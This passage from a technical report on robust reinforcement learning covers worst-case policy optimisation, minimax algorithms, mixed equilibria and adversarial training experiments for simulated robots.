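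## Can a robust policy be found without an equilibrium?

A policy θ is robust if its worst-case return Φ(θ), the return it guarantees, is high. The definition of Φ does not involve an equilibrium, so θ need not be a best reply to any particular adversary. Han and colleagues' existence argument also applies here. If J is continuous and both players choose from compact sets, some θ maximises Φ whether or not the game has a saddle point.

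In the earlier game J = −(θ − ω)², which has no pure equilibrium, the adversary's best reply is whichever end of the interval from 0 to 1 is further from θ, so

Φ(θ) = −max(θ, 1 − θ)².

This is highest at θ = ½.

Maximising Φ can still be difficult, because it requires a reliable way to compute the worst case and Φ usually has kinks and several peaks. The best single policy may also guarantee less than a mixture. In the shift game, the best single policy guarantees 0.64 and a mixture guarantees 0.81.

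### Leader and follower

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first. A Stackelberg solution is a pair (θ*, ω*) in which θ* maximises Φ and ω* is a best reply to θ*. The leader's choice θ* need not be a best reply to ω*. In the example, (½, 1) is a Stackelberg solution, although the protagonist would switch to θ = 1 if the adversary were sure to stay at ω = 1.

Danskin's theorem gives the slope of Φ. Suppose the adversary's set is compact, and J and its gradient in θ are continuous. Then the slope of Φ in a direction d is the smallest value of ∇_θ J(θ, ω) · d over all best replies ω to θ. If there is only one best reply ω*, Φ is differentiable at θ and

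∇Φ(θ) = ∇_θ J(θ, ω*).

The theorem does not require convexity. The best reply may change with θ, but this has no first-order effect on the return because ω* minimises J.

In the example, the best reply to θ = 0.2 is ω = 1, and the slope is 1.6. At θ = ½ both ends are best replies, with slopes of 1 and −1, so Φ has a kink there and falls in both directions.

The theorem suggests repeatedly solving the adversary's problem and then taking one protagonist step against the solution. From θ = 0.2 with step size 0.1, θ moves to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.47, and then keeps oscillating around ½. Shrinking the steps makes θ converge.

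Ordinary gradient descent-ascent does much worse. From (0.2, 0.3) with equal steps, both players move upwards until the adversary stops at 1 and the protagonist reaches the same point. Training ends with a return of 0, but θ = 1 guarantees only −1, the least of any choice. Speeding up the adversary does not help, because its gradient keeps it at 1 even after θ passes ½, when its best reply is 0. The method therefore needs a global best reply, which gradient steps can find reliably if J is convex in ω.

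### A faster adversary

Lin, Jin and Jordan study this favourable case in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*. The adversary takes much larger steps than the protagonist, as in the two-speed method of Daskalakis and colleagues.

If the curvature of J in ω is bounded away from zero, the best reply is unique and moves smoothly with θ. Φ is then smooth, and the method needs on the order of κ²/ε² gradient evaluations, where κ is the ratio of J's largest curvature to its smallest curvature in ω. Without this condition, the best reply can jump after a tiny change in θ. Φ still changes slowly, so the proof tracks the gap between J(θ, ω) and Φ(θ) instead of the distance to the best reply. The adversary's steps must be larger than the policy's by a factor of order 1/ε⁴, and the bound rises to order 1/ε⁶ evaluations, or 1/ε⁸ with noisy gradients.

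These bounds concern stationary points of Φ, which need a careful definition because Φ has kinks. In the earlier example, the slope of Φ is at least 1 in size everywhere except at ½, so an algorithm could get very close to the maximum without the slope becoming small. Lin, Jin and Jordan therefore measure the gradient of the Moreau envelope, the smoothed copy of Φ from the previous section, with λ = 1/(2ℓ), where ℓ limits how fast the gradient of J can change. If the envelope's gradient is at most ε in size, some policy within ε/(2ℓ) of the current one has a weighted average of slopes against its worst cases that is also at most ε in size. In the example ℓ is 4, so for small ε the stationary choices are those within ε/8 of ½.

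The guarantee again applies to a policy chosen at random from those produced during the run, not to the final one. The adversary may also still be changing a lot when θ has nearly stopped changing.

A stationary point of Φ can also be a very poor policy. In the shift game, J = (0.9a + 0.1b)² is convex in b, as the theorem requires. But the adversary can cancel any action a between −1/9 and 1/9, so Φ is 0 throughout this range and every action in it is stationary. Suppose training starts at a = 0.05 and b = 0 with small steps. If the adversary's steps are 1,000 times the protagonist's, the run settles near a = 0.054, where the guaranteed return is 0. With equal steps, it reaches a = 1, where the guaranteed return is 0.64. The slower adversary gives the better policy here because the protagonist leaves the flat range before the adversary can cancel its action.

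### How far the bounds have improved

By 2019, nested-loop methods, which solve a regularised game before each move, needed only about 1/ε³ evaluations. Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, reach 1/ε³ with at most three gradient evaluations per round. A quadratic penalty keeps the protagonist close to a reference point, which makes the regularised game convex-concave. The reference point moves every round, even if the players have not yet solved that game. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, the bound for single-loop methods falls from a million evaluations in 2020 to a thousand.

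This rate cannot improve much further. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that no method can achieve a better rate than 1/ε³ if it changes a variable only after some gradient has been non-zero in it. With noisy gradients the limit is 1/ε⁶, which an earlier method attains. The proof uses a game built as a chain, in which each new protagonist variable comes into play only after information has passed through a block of the adversary's variables.

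*Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound for deterministic methods of order

(ℓΔ/ε²) · (1 + ℓD/ε),

where Δ limits how much Φ can improve and D is the diameter of the adversary's set. The first factor is the usual cost of non-convex optimisation, and the second is the extra cost of having an adversary. If D is small compared with ε/ℓ, the adversary adds almost nothing.

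In robust reinforcement learning, these results apply when the adversary chooses rewards from a convex set or weights over fixed environments. They guarantee a stationary point of Φ but not a global maximum, which is NP-hard to find in general.

### Correcting the protagonist's gradient

In practice the adversary often lags behind its best reply, and ∇_θ J is then not the slope of Φ. A Stackelberg leader can correct for this by anticipating how the follower will respond. If the follower's reply lies inside its set and J has positive curvature in ω, the chain rule gives the corrected gradient

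∇_θ J − ∇²_θω J (∇²_ωω J)⁻¹ ∇_ω J.

Here ∇²_ωω J is the matrix of second derivatives in the adversary's variables, and ∇²_θω J is the matrix of mixed second derivatives. At an exact best reply, ∇_ω J is zero, so the correction is zero and the formula reduces to Danskin's.

If J = θω + ½ω², the adversary's best reply is ω = −θ, so Φ = −½θ². The ordinary gradient in θ is ω, which can have either sign when the adversary has not yet reached its best reply. The corrected gradient is ω − (θ + ω) = −θ, which is the exact slope of Φ for every ω. For objectives that are not quadratic, the corrected gradient only approximates that slope.

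The correction takes a lot of memory or computation. For an adversary with a million weights, ∇²_ωω J has 10¹² entries, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. An iterative solver avoids storing the matrix, but each iteration takes a few times as much computation as one gradient evaluation. The matrix may also be singular for a neural network, so the solver usually needs a regularising term that makes the correction less accurate. In reinforcement learning, the second derivatives also have to be estimated from sampled episodes, which adds noise.

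The formula can fail when J is not convex in ω. For J = −(θ − ω)², the correction cancels the ordinary gradient, so the protagonist never changes θ.

### Policy gradients for robust decision processes

When transitions are uncertain, the return is not convex in the adversary's choice, so the bounds above do not apply. But if the uncertainty set is rectangular and the policy can set its action probabilities separately in every state, gradient methods can reach a global maximum of Φ.

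In each round, the double-loop method of Wang and colleagues first finds transition probabilities within a set tolerance of the worst case for the current policy. It then takes one gradient step for the policy against them. The tolerance shrinks by at least the factor γ each round, so the early worst-case estimates can be rough. The method needs at most on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy steps to find a policy whose guarantee is within ε of the best.

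The guarantee can be global when the uncertainty set is convex and separate for each state, and episodes can start in any state. Suppose a policy is stationary for Φ, meaning that some weighted average of its gradients against worst-case environments offers no improvement. Under these conditions, every worst-case environment is worst from all states at once, so they all give the same continuation values. In each state, averaging the gradients is therefore the same as averaging the transition probabilities, weighted by how often the policy visits that state in each environment. The averaged environment is also in the set and also a worst case. The policy is thus stationary against a single environment, and gradient dominance makes it a best reply to that environment. The policy and the averaged environment form an equilibrium, so the policy maximises Φ.

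This argument relies on the same structure that makes an equilibrium exist. But the method can also succeed in a game without one, such as the three-state example where Nature can only set p to 0 or 1. By Grand-Clément's result, Φ is the same in this game as in the version that allows intermediate values, so following Φ still leads to the even policy.

The inner loop can require a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues prove that projected gradient steps solve it for rectangular convex sets, but their bound on the number of steps is very loose. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, a visit mismatch of 10 and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps. Dynamic programming needs about 44 rounds for the same accuracy, since each round multiplies the error by γ.

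*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the projected steps with mirror descent, which uses a measure of distance suited to probabilities. Given a solver for the inner problem, this lowers the bound to 1/ε policy steps, or to order log(1/ε) when the uncertainty set is defined separately for each state and the policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves.

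The method in *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2024) has no inner loop. Each round updates the policy and the transition probabilities once, with quadratic penalties that keep both close to slowly moving reference points. The method reaches a global optimum in order 1/ε⁴ rounds when the sets of allowed transition probabilities are convex and separate for each state (rectangular). The proof uses gradient dominance, which rectangular sets provide, instead of convexity in the adversary's choice.

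Even when the uncertainty set is rectangular, its shape affects how hard the worst case is to compute. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and Chatterjee, 2026) proves that policy iteration is efficient when distance from the estimated probabilities is measured by the sum of the absolute differences or by the largest difference. It also proves hardness results for some measures in between.

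For large state spaces, *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) estimates the worst case from samples and certifies the accuracy of the estimate. Its algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with about 1/ε² samples, however many states there are. The method requires every possible transition model to be a mixture of environments from a given list, all of which the algorithm can sample.

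Another option is to simulate the worst case and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024) draw several possible next states from a simulator and keep one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(−v(s′)/κ), where v is the estimated value and a smaller κ favors low-value states more strongly. With κ = 10 and two sampled states worth 10 and 0, the agent moves to the worse state 73% of the time. For a fixed policy and an uncertainty set defined by KL divergence, the exact version of this procedure converges to the worst case. The method requires a simulator that can replay the same step many times.

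### When uncertainty is shared across states

Wang and colleagues state that, given a solver for the inner problem, their double-loop method reaches the global optimum for any compact uncertainty set, even a coupled one, but a small example contradicts this.

A robot may meet two forks. Three episodes in four start at the first fork, and the rest start at the second. In environment 1, turning left at the first fork leads to the goal and turning right leads to the second fork, where left means a crash and right leads to the goal. Environment 2 is the mirror image. Reaching the goal pays 1, and turning left at the first fork pays an extra 0.2 in both environments. If the robot turns left with probability p at the first fork and q at the second, its returns without discounting are

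J₁ = ¾[1 − (1 − p)q + 0.2p] + ¼(1 − q)
J₂ = ¾[1 − p(1 − q) + 0.2p] + ¼q.

At p = 0 and q = 0.2, both returns are 0.8, and every small change in the policy lowers at least one of them. The policy is therefore a local maximum of Φ, and small gradient steps stay near it, even though p = 1 and q = 0.8 guarantee 0.95. The inner problem is easy here, since finding the worst case only requires comparing two numbers. The return in each environment satisfies gradient dominance, but the minimum of the two returns does not. The averaging argument fails because it needs an environment that mixes the two differently at each fork, which the set does not contain.

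For many coupled sets, the inner problem is also hard. Kumar and colleagues simplify it for balls of transition probabilities small enough to keep every probability valid. They write the ball as a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the adversary's budget among the state-action pairs. For each division, the worst case shifts probability in one common direction, from states with high values to states with low ones. The adversary's problem then reduces to choosing the division and the direction, and the best division depends partly on which states the policy visits most often.

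*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) credits this work with a polynomial-time evaluation method for balls defined by the sum of absolute differences. It also describes methods that find the global worst case for more general coupled sets but require substantial computation. Kumar and colleagues repeat the bound of 1/ε⁴ policy steps for coupled sets, given a solver for the worst case. However, the fork example shows that a perfect solver is not enough in general.

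### No-regret learning

Guha (2023), in *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics*, takes a different route. In each round t the protagonist picks a policy π_t, and an environment player sees it and picks an environment W_t. A player's regret is the average amount by which its choices did worse than the best fixed choice in hindsight. The definitions of the two regrets give

min_W average of J(π_t, W)
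≥ average of J(π_t, W_t) − environment's regret
≥ max_π average of J(π, W_t) − both regrets
≥ max_π min_W J(π, W) − both regrets.

If both regrets vanish, the policies from the run together guarantee at least as much as the best single policy. This result does not require convexity or an equilibrium.

Making the regrets vanish is harder. Guha's protagonist uses follow-the-perturbed-leader, which picks the policy that would have done best against all past environments, with random noise added to the objective. The environment player picks the worst environment for the current policy. For policies that set each action probability directly, Guha states that the error after T rounds is the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√T and the error from solving each player's problem by gradient steps, and that the uncertainty set only has to be convex.

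The fork example shows that those gradient steps can miss the best policy against past environments. If both environments have appeared equally often, the policy p = q = 0 earns 0.875 on average and every small change lowers this, yet p = q = 1 earns 1.025. Nature, the environment player, has a similar problem when states share an uncertain quantity. In the game with two doors, suppose the robot picks the left door with probability 0.6. At p = 0 the robot gets through with probability 0.6, and Nature's gradient keeps p there, although p = 1 would lower the probability to 0.4.

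Letting the environment see the policy can also keep the protagonist's regret from vanishing. In the shift game, an adversary that sees each action can hold the return to at most 0.64 in every round. But either a = 1 or a = −1 would have earned at least 0.81 on average against the adversary's past choices. The protagonist's average regret is therefore at least 0.17, however long the game lasts.

Even when both regrets vanish, the bound applies only to a mixture that draws one of the run's policies at random at the start of each episode. It does not apply to the last policy or to any other single policy from the run.

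## Can a mixture of policies restore the equilibrium?

A mixture restores the equilibrium in every zero-sum game with a continuous return and compact sets of choices. Finding that mixture is much harder than proving it exists. The two best-known attempts to use the idea for robust robots still deploy a single policy.

### Glicksberg's theorem

In *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952), Glicksberg proved that if J is continuous, whatever its shape, and both players choose from compact sets, there are distributions p over θ and q over ω such that neither player gains by changing its own distribution.

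The shape stops mattering because each player now chooses probabilities. The expected return is

J(p, q) = ∬ J(θ, ω) dp(θ) dq(ω).

If the protagonist uses p₁ with probability λ and p₂ otherwise, its expected return is λJ(p₁, q) + (1 − λ)J(p₂, q). The expected return is therefore linear in p, and likewise in q, whatever the shape of J in θ and ω. If two distributions are both best replies, so is every mixture of them, so the best replies form a convex set, as Nash's argument requires. Glicksberg extended the fixed-point theorem behind that argument to infinite-dimensional spaces, such as the space of all distributions over a continuous set.

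In the earlier shift game, mixing raises the protagonist's guarantee from 0.64 to 0.81. In the game with J = −(θ − ω)², mixing creates an equilibrium but leaves the guarantee at −¼. The adversary plays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the protagonist still plays ½.

Mixing policies raises the dimension of the problem, because a player must choose a distribution over policy weights instead of the weights themselves. If each weight can take 100 values, a distribution over one weight consists of 100 probabilities, over two weights 10,000, and over d weights 100^d. When J is convex in the adversary's m variables, the protagonist needs to mix at most m + 1 policies, but in general no finite number is sure to be enough.

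The theorem also fails for unbounded weights. If J = tanh(θ − ω), each player does better by choosing a larger number. Whatever distribution the protagonist uses, the adversary can pick ω so large that the expected return is close to −1. If the adversary commits first, the protagonist can bring the return close to 1 in the same way. So even with mixed strategies, the value of the game differs by 2 depending on who commits first.

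### One draw per episode

A mixture over parameters draws one policy per episode, whereas a stochastic policy draws a new action at every step. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south.

Suppose an adversary controls a wind that pushes the robot sideways by one unit per step for 100 steps. An adversary that draws a direction once per episode pushes the robot 100 units to one side. An adversary that draws a new direction at every step typically pushes it only about 10 units, because most of the pushes cancel. A robot trained against the second adversary never experiences a strong, steady wind. The usual policies for continuous control add Gaussian noise to each action, so they cannot pick one of two wind directions at random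 and keep it for the whole episode. A policy with memory could, because it can repeat its first choice.

A mixture guarantees the protagonist an average return over draws, and only if the adversary does not see the draw. In the shift game, if the adversary plays −1, the protagonist gets 0.64 when it draws a = 1 and 1 when it draws a = −1, or 0.82 on average. Averaging the parameters instead of drawing from them would be a mistake, because the average of 1 and −1 is 0, and a = 0 guarantees a return of 0, the lowest guarantee of any action.

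### Sampling with noisy gradients

Kamalaruban and colleagues look for a mixed equilibrium with an algorithm they call MixedNE-LD, short for "mixed Nash equilibrium via Langevin dynamics". Langevin dynamics is a way to draw samples from a distribution by adding noise to gradient steps. If the adversary stays at ω, the protagonist repeats

θ_new = θ + η ∇_θ J(θ, ω) + √(2η) ε ξ,

where ξ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. With small steps and under suitable conditions, θ eventually behaves like a sample from the density proportional to exp(J(θ, ω)/ε²), so the method visits high returns most often. The smaller ε is, the more the samples concentrate on the best choices.

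Each round of MixedNE-LD starts from a pair (θ_t, ω_t) and has three steps:

1. The protagonist takes K noisy steps up the gradient while ω stays at ω_t. Separately, the adversary takes K noisy steps down the gradient while θ stays at θ_t.
2. Each player keeps a running average of its samples. The protagonist's average θ̄ starts at θ_t, and each new sample changes it to (1 − β)θ̄ + β · sample.
3. The next pair combines the old parameters with the averages. For the protagonist, θ_{t+1} = (1 − β)θ_t + βθ̄.

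The algorithm simplifies an earlier method that updates whole distributions by replacing each distribution with an approximate mean. It returns the last pair of parameter vectors, one per player, rather than a mixture. In the shift game, no such output can guarantee more than 0.64. Kamalaruban and colleagues say that their toy examples are meant to show more stable training, not a better solution concept.

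### Does the noise help the players escape?

The evidence for stabler training begins with the toy objective J = θ²ω² − θω, where gradient methods can settle on the false solutions θω = ½. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that if the players start on that curve and take two noisy steps with ε = 1, the expected value of θω falls by

4η²[η(θ² + ω²) + 14η²].

With η = 0.1 and a start at θ = ω ≈ 0.71, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.49. They describe this as a decrease in the distance to the equilibrium at (0, 0), but that distance grows. By the same kind of calculation, the expected value of θ² + ω² rises by more than 8η, here from 1 to more than 1.8.

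The algorithm in the proof also differs from the one in their toy runs. It leaves out the inner loop and the averaging, and its noise is 100 times larger. With ε = 0.01, as in the runs, the expected fall in θω from the same start is only about 0.0000004.

The toy runs do escape, but the inner loop explains this better than the theorem does. The false solution (1, ½) attracts ordinary gradient descent-ascent because the adversary moves at the same time as the protagonist and pulls the pair back to the curve faster than the protagonist leaves it. In the toy runs, ω stays fixed for 50 inner steps. Since J is convex in θ, each of these steps multiplies θ's distance from the false solution by 1.05, and all 50 multiply it by about 11. The noise therefore only has to move the players slightly off the curve.

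### The robot experiments

Kamalaruban and colleagues then trained neural networks on eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Reacher, Humanoid and Inverted Pendulum. The robot executed 90% of the protagonist's action plus 10% of the adversary's, as in the shift game with α = 0.1. They compared MixedNE-LD with gradient descent-ascent and with an adaptive form of extragradient. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 500,000 environment steps per seed.

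At test time they removed the adversary and changed the robot's mass or the friction. MixedNE-LD earned more reward than both baselines across these changes, including on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' method had failed. It also did better when they built it into TD3, a different training algorithm.

Several details make it doubtful that a mixed equilibrium explains these gains. In the main experiments, K starts at 1 and grows slowly while the noise shrinks. K stays at 1 for about the first 69,000 updates, and by then the noise has dropped to 3% of its initial size. K would reach its maximum of 15 after about 271,000 updates, when the noise is about a millionth of its initial size. With K = 1, the three steps above reduce to

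θ_{t+1} = θ_t + β² · (one noisy gradient step),

which is gradient descent-ascent with noise. So while the noise is large the method takes only one inner step, and when it takes many inner steps there is hardly any noise left to sample with.

The tuning also favoured the new method. For each task, MixedNE-LD used the best of 24 settings (four levels of parameter noise combined with six levels of action noise), while each baseline used the best of only six. If scores differed only by chance, the best of 24 would beat the best of six by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. The chosen initial parameter noise ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01 across the tasks, the whole range tested, so a new task would probably need its own search.

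The most telling comparison is with a one-player version that used K = 1 and the same kind of noise. It performed as well as or better than the baselines that trained against an adversary. Since there is no game in this version, its robustness cannot come from an equilibrium.

Noise may help because it favours broad peaks of the return J over narrow ones. If one peak has height 1 and width 0.01, and another has height 0.9 and width 1, a sampler with density proportional to exp(J/0.1) spends about 37 times as long on the broad peak. If a change in mass or friction shifts the peaks slightly, a policy on the broad peak loses less return.

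*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), a later application, uses similar noisy updates to train an ensemble of agent and adversary policies for drones. An operator could draw a policy at random from such an ensemble, as a mixture requires.

### Training against several adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues use a mixture of policies only for the adversary. They train one protagonist against a population of adversaries, drawing one uniformly at random at the start of each episode. Each adversary learns only from its own episodes. The adversaries differ only because of their starting weights and the randomness in their gradients.

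In the game J = −(θ − ω)², a mixture of adversaries can help the protagonist. If two adversaries start on opposite sides of the protagonist, gradient steps push them to 0 and 1, and the protagonist settles at ½, its best choice. A single adversary can lead the protagonist to 1, its worst choice. But giving the adversaries equal probabilities is restrictive. With three adversaries, two can end up at 1 and one at 0, and the protagonist then settles at ⅔, where its guaranteed payoff is −0.44 instead of the −0.25 it would get at ½.

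In the experiments, the robot's actions range from −1 to 1, and the adversary adds up to 0.25 to each. The table shows the average return over ten seeds on eight test tasks, which set high friction on some parts of the robot's body and low friction on others. The last column is for domain randomisation, which trains without an adversary on random masses and frictions that a designer has chosen.

| Robot | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomisation |
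|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Compared with one adversary, three raise the return by 75% on Hopper, 7% on Half-Cheetah and 2% on Ant. Five adversaries are no better than one on Ant. On Hopper, test returns peak at three adversaries and then tend to fall as more are added. Total training is the same for every population size, so each adversary in a larger population learns from less data.

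Vinitsky and colleagues also swapped adversaries between training runs. Protagonists trained with one adversary earned high returns against it but did very badly against adversaries from runs with other seeds. Protagonists trained with three adversaries still did well against those from one another's runs. A high return at the end of single-adversary training may therefore show only that the protagonist has learned to beat that one adversary.

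It is unclear why populations of adversaries help. A population might approximate a mixed equilibrium, or it might just be more likely to contain one strong adversary. One proposed test is to give a single adversary a random input, which would let one network represent a mixture. If that worked as well as a population, it would support the equilibrium explanation.

### Adding one best reply at a time

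The double oracle algorithm, which dates from 2003, builds mixtures for both players. It starts with one policy for each, solves the small game between the policies found so far, then finds each player's best reply from the full set of policies. It adds these replies and repeats until neither improves on the current solution.

Suppose a robot can brace against a north wind, brace against a south wind, or walk upright. The entries are returns.

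| | North wind | South wind | No wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brace north** | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| **Brace south** | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| **Walk upright** | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The best single policy is to walk upright, which guarantees 3. Start the algorithm with "brace north" and "north wind":

1. "Brace north" is already the best reply to a north wind. The adversary's best reply is a south wind, so the algorithm adds it.
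2. In the new small game the adversary chooses the south wind, and the return is 0. The robot's best reply is to brace south, so the algorithm adds that.
3. The small game now has two policies on each side. Both players choose each of theirs with probability ½, and the value is 4.
4. Against this wind, walking upright earns only 3. Against this robot, no wind would give a return of 5. Neither reply helps the player who would make it, so the algorithm stops.

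The result is an equilibrium of the full game, although the algorithm never added "walk upright" or "no wind". The small game's value went from 8 to 0 to 4, so stopping early could have left the robot with a poor policy.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply this scheme to large games by using reinforcement learning to find approximate best replies, so each reply takes a full training run. Double oracle must stop eventually if the number of deterministic policies is finite, because every round but the last adds a new policy. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that it typically needs tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in very large games.

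They also prove that double oracle can take exponentially many rounds, even when a pure equilibrium exists. In one game, both players name a number by choosing its k binary digits one at a time. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the largest possible number. But when the largest number found so far is M, the best reply is never more than M + 1, so the largest number found rises by at most one per round. With 30 digits and a random start, double oracle needs hundreds of millions of rounds on average. In another of their games, the exact equilibrium requires a mixture of exponentially many policies, though finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes only about 1/ε rounds.

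Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, attribute part of the problem to the choice of opponent strategy that each new policy is trained to beat. They prove that for any rule based only on payoffs between policies already in the population, there is a game in which it either fails or adds every policy. Their method trains several candidate policies and estimates, for each, how much a new opponent could gain against the best mixture available once that candidate is added. It keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. In their experiments, the method found better approximate equilibria while adding fewer policies.

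Double oracle can also be improved by changing the weight a new policy gets. An online version raises the weights of policies that do well, but resets all weights to be equal whenever it adds a policy. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new policy the weight it would have if it had been included from the start. This takes little computation because the expected return is linear in the opponent's mixture, so a policy's total past payoff is the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average mixture. If two old policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one would have weight 3, they get probabilities ⅓, ⅙ and ½, whereas a reset would give each ⅓.

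With k policies and T rounds, this improves the error bound from order √(k ln k/T) to √(k/T), if the total cost of adding policies grows no faster than k. The bound requires exact payoffs and covers only deviations to policies already in the population. In tests on matrix games, poker and the card game Goofspiel, giving the reconstructed history less influence often worked better than using it in full.

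### Fictitious play

Fictitious play is an older method that keeps every past choice. In every round, each player chooses a best reply to the average of the other's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a finite zero-sum game these averages approach the set of equilibria. To play its average, the protagonist draws one of its past policies at random.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error of fictitious play falls like t^(−1/2) after t rounds. Later work found slower examples, but they relied on breaking ties between best replies unfavourably. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the conjecture without relying on such tie-breaking. It used a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the error falls no faster than t^(−1/3).

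In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) prove that there is no limit to how slow the rate can be. For every k ≥ 2, they enlarge rock-paper-scissors step by step into a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player, in which the error after t rounds falls like t^(−1/k). A computer has checked the proof in Lean. With 20 actions per player (k = 4), reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, and in deep reinforcement learning each round would need a new best reply.

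The averages may also never settle. Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that this happens in games where one player has a continuous range of equilibrium strategies that all use every action. Suppose the protagonist has two actions, and the adversary's three choices give those actions returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (¼, ¼). Playing the first action with any probability from ¼ to ¾ guarantees ¼, but the protagonist's average play never settles on any one of these probabilities. This does little harm to robustness, because every strategy close to that range guarantees almost ¼, but it makes waiting for the averages to stop moving a bad stopping rule.

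### Many networks at once

Particle methods represent each player's distribution by N parameter vectors that learn together. Each protagonist vector θᵢ follows its average gradient against all the adversary's vectors, plus noise:

dθᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ ∇_θ J(θᵢ, ωⱼ) dt + √(2τ) dBᵢ,

where Bᵢ is random (Brownian) motion and τ sets the amount of noise. The adversary's vectors follow the same rule with the sign of the gradient reversed. Unlike MixedNE-LD, this keeps the whole set of vectors, so the protagonist can draw from it.

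As N grows, the two sets behave like smooth distributions that follow a flow called mean-field Langevin descent-ascent. The noise acts like an entropy bonus of weight τ on each player's distribution. With this bonus, a smooth game on a compact space without a boundary has exactly one mixed equilibrium, in which p is proportional to exp(E_q[J]/τ) and q to exp(−E_p[J]/τ). If the flow converges, it converges to this equilibrium.

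Until this year, nobody knew whether it always converges. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, prove that it does not. In the report's notation, their game is

J = αθω + ½θ² − θ⁴/12 − ½ω² + ω⁴/12.

This game has no pure equilibrium. Its only stationary point is (0, 0), where the protagonist would gain by moving. Without noise, almost every starting point leads to a cycle, which is close to a circle of radius 2 when α is large. With large α and little noise, a distribution that starts concentrated near the cycle circles along it forever. The mixed equilibrium exists, but the flow does not converge to it from such a distribution.

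*Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on a compact space without a boundary, the flow converges to the equilibrium exponentially fast if the two starting distributions are close enough to it. With N particles, the same holds for a time exponential in N, up to an error that shrinks as N grows. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2026) independently proves a similar result using a different measure of closeness. Neither result provides a way to find a close enough start for a neural network.

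Convergence from any starting point requires changing the method. Seo and colleagues report that earlier work proved such convergence, under suitable conditions, for versions in which one player's distribution moves much faster than the other's, as in the two-speed methods for single policies.

All of these methods take more computation than training one pair of networks. With 100 networks per player, a full particle step needs gradients for 10,000 pairs. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that recent methods that train populations for diversity and robustness remain sensitive to how developers tune the adversaries, and that enlarging these populations brings diminishing returns. It adds that when computation for best replies is limited, the population generally fills with under-trained policies. An under-trained adversary makes the protagonist's mixture look more robust than it is.

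## What do experiments with deep networks show?

Training against an adversary often helps neural policies cope with masses, frictions and forces that were absent from training. The experiments provide much less evidence about equilibria, because most measure how well a policy performs, not how much either player could gain by changing its strategy.

### The first experiments

Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots on five tasks. In one, the robot balanced a pole on a cart. In the others, a half-cheetah, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker had to move forward. Both players were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. They took turns training, with one frozen while the other learned. For comparison, the team ran the same learning algorithm without an adversary. They trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds.

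On the unchanged robots, adversarial training gave a higher average return in all four movement tasks, and both methods solved the pole task. The best single policies were closer. The best policy from adversarial training scored higher on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the walker (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on the swimmer (354 against 358) and the hopper (3,590 against 3,614). On the swimmer and hopper, the higher average must have come from better results in the weaker runs.

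The adversarially trained policies also lost less return when the team changed the robots' mass or friction, although the adversary had only applied forces during training. Those forces made sense. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to keep the pole from falling.

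In a final test, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. Their policies again did better than the baseline, but had already been trained against the same kind of adversary.

### Replacing or shifting the action

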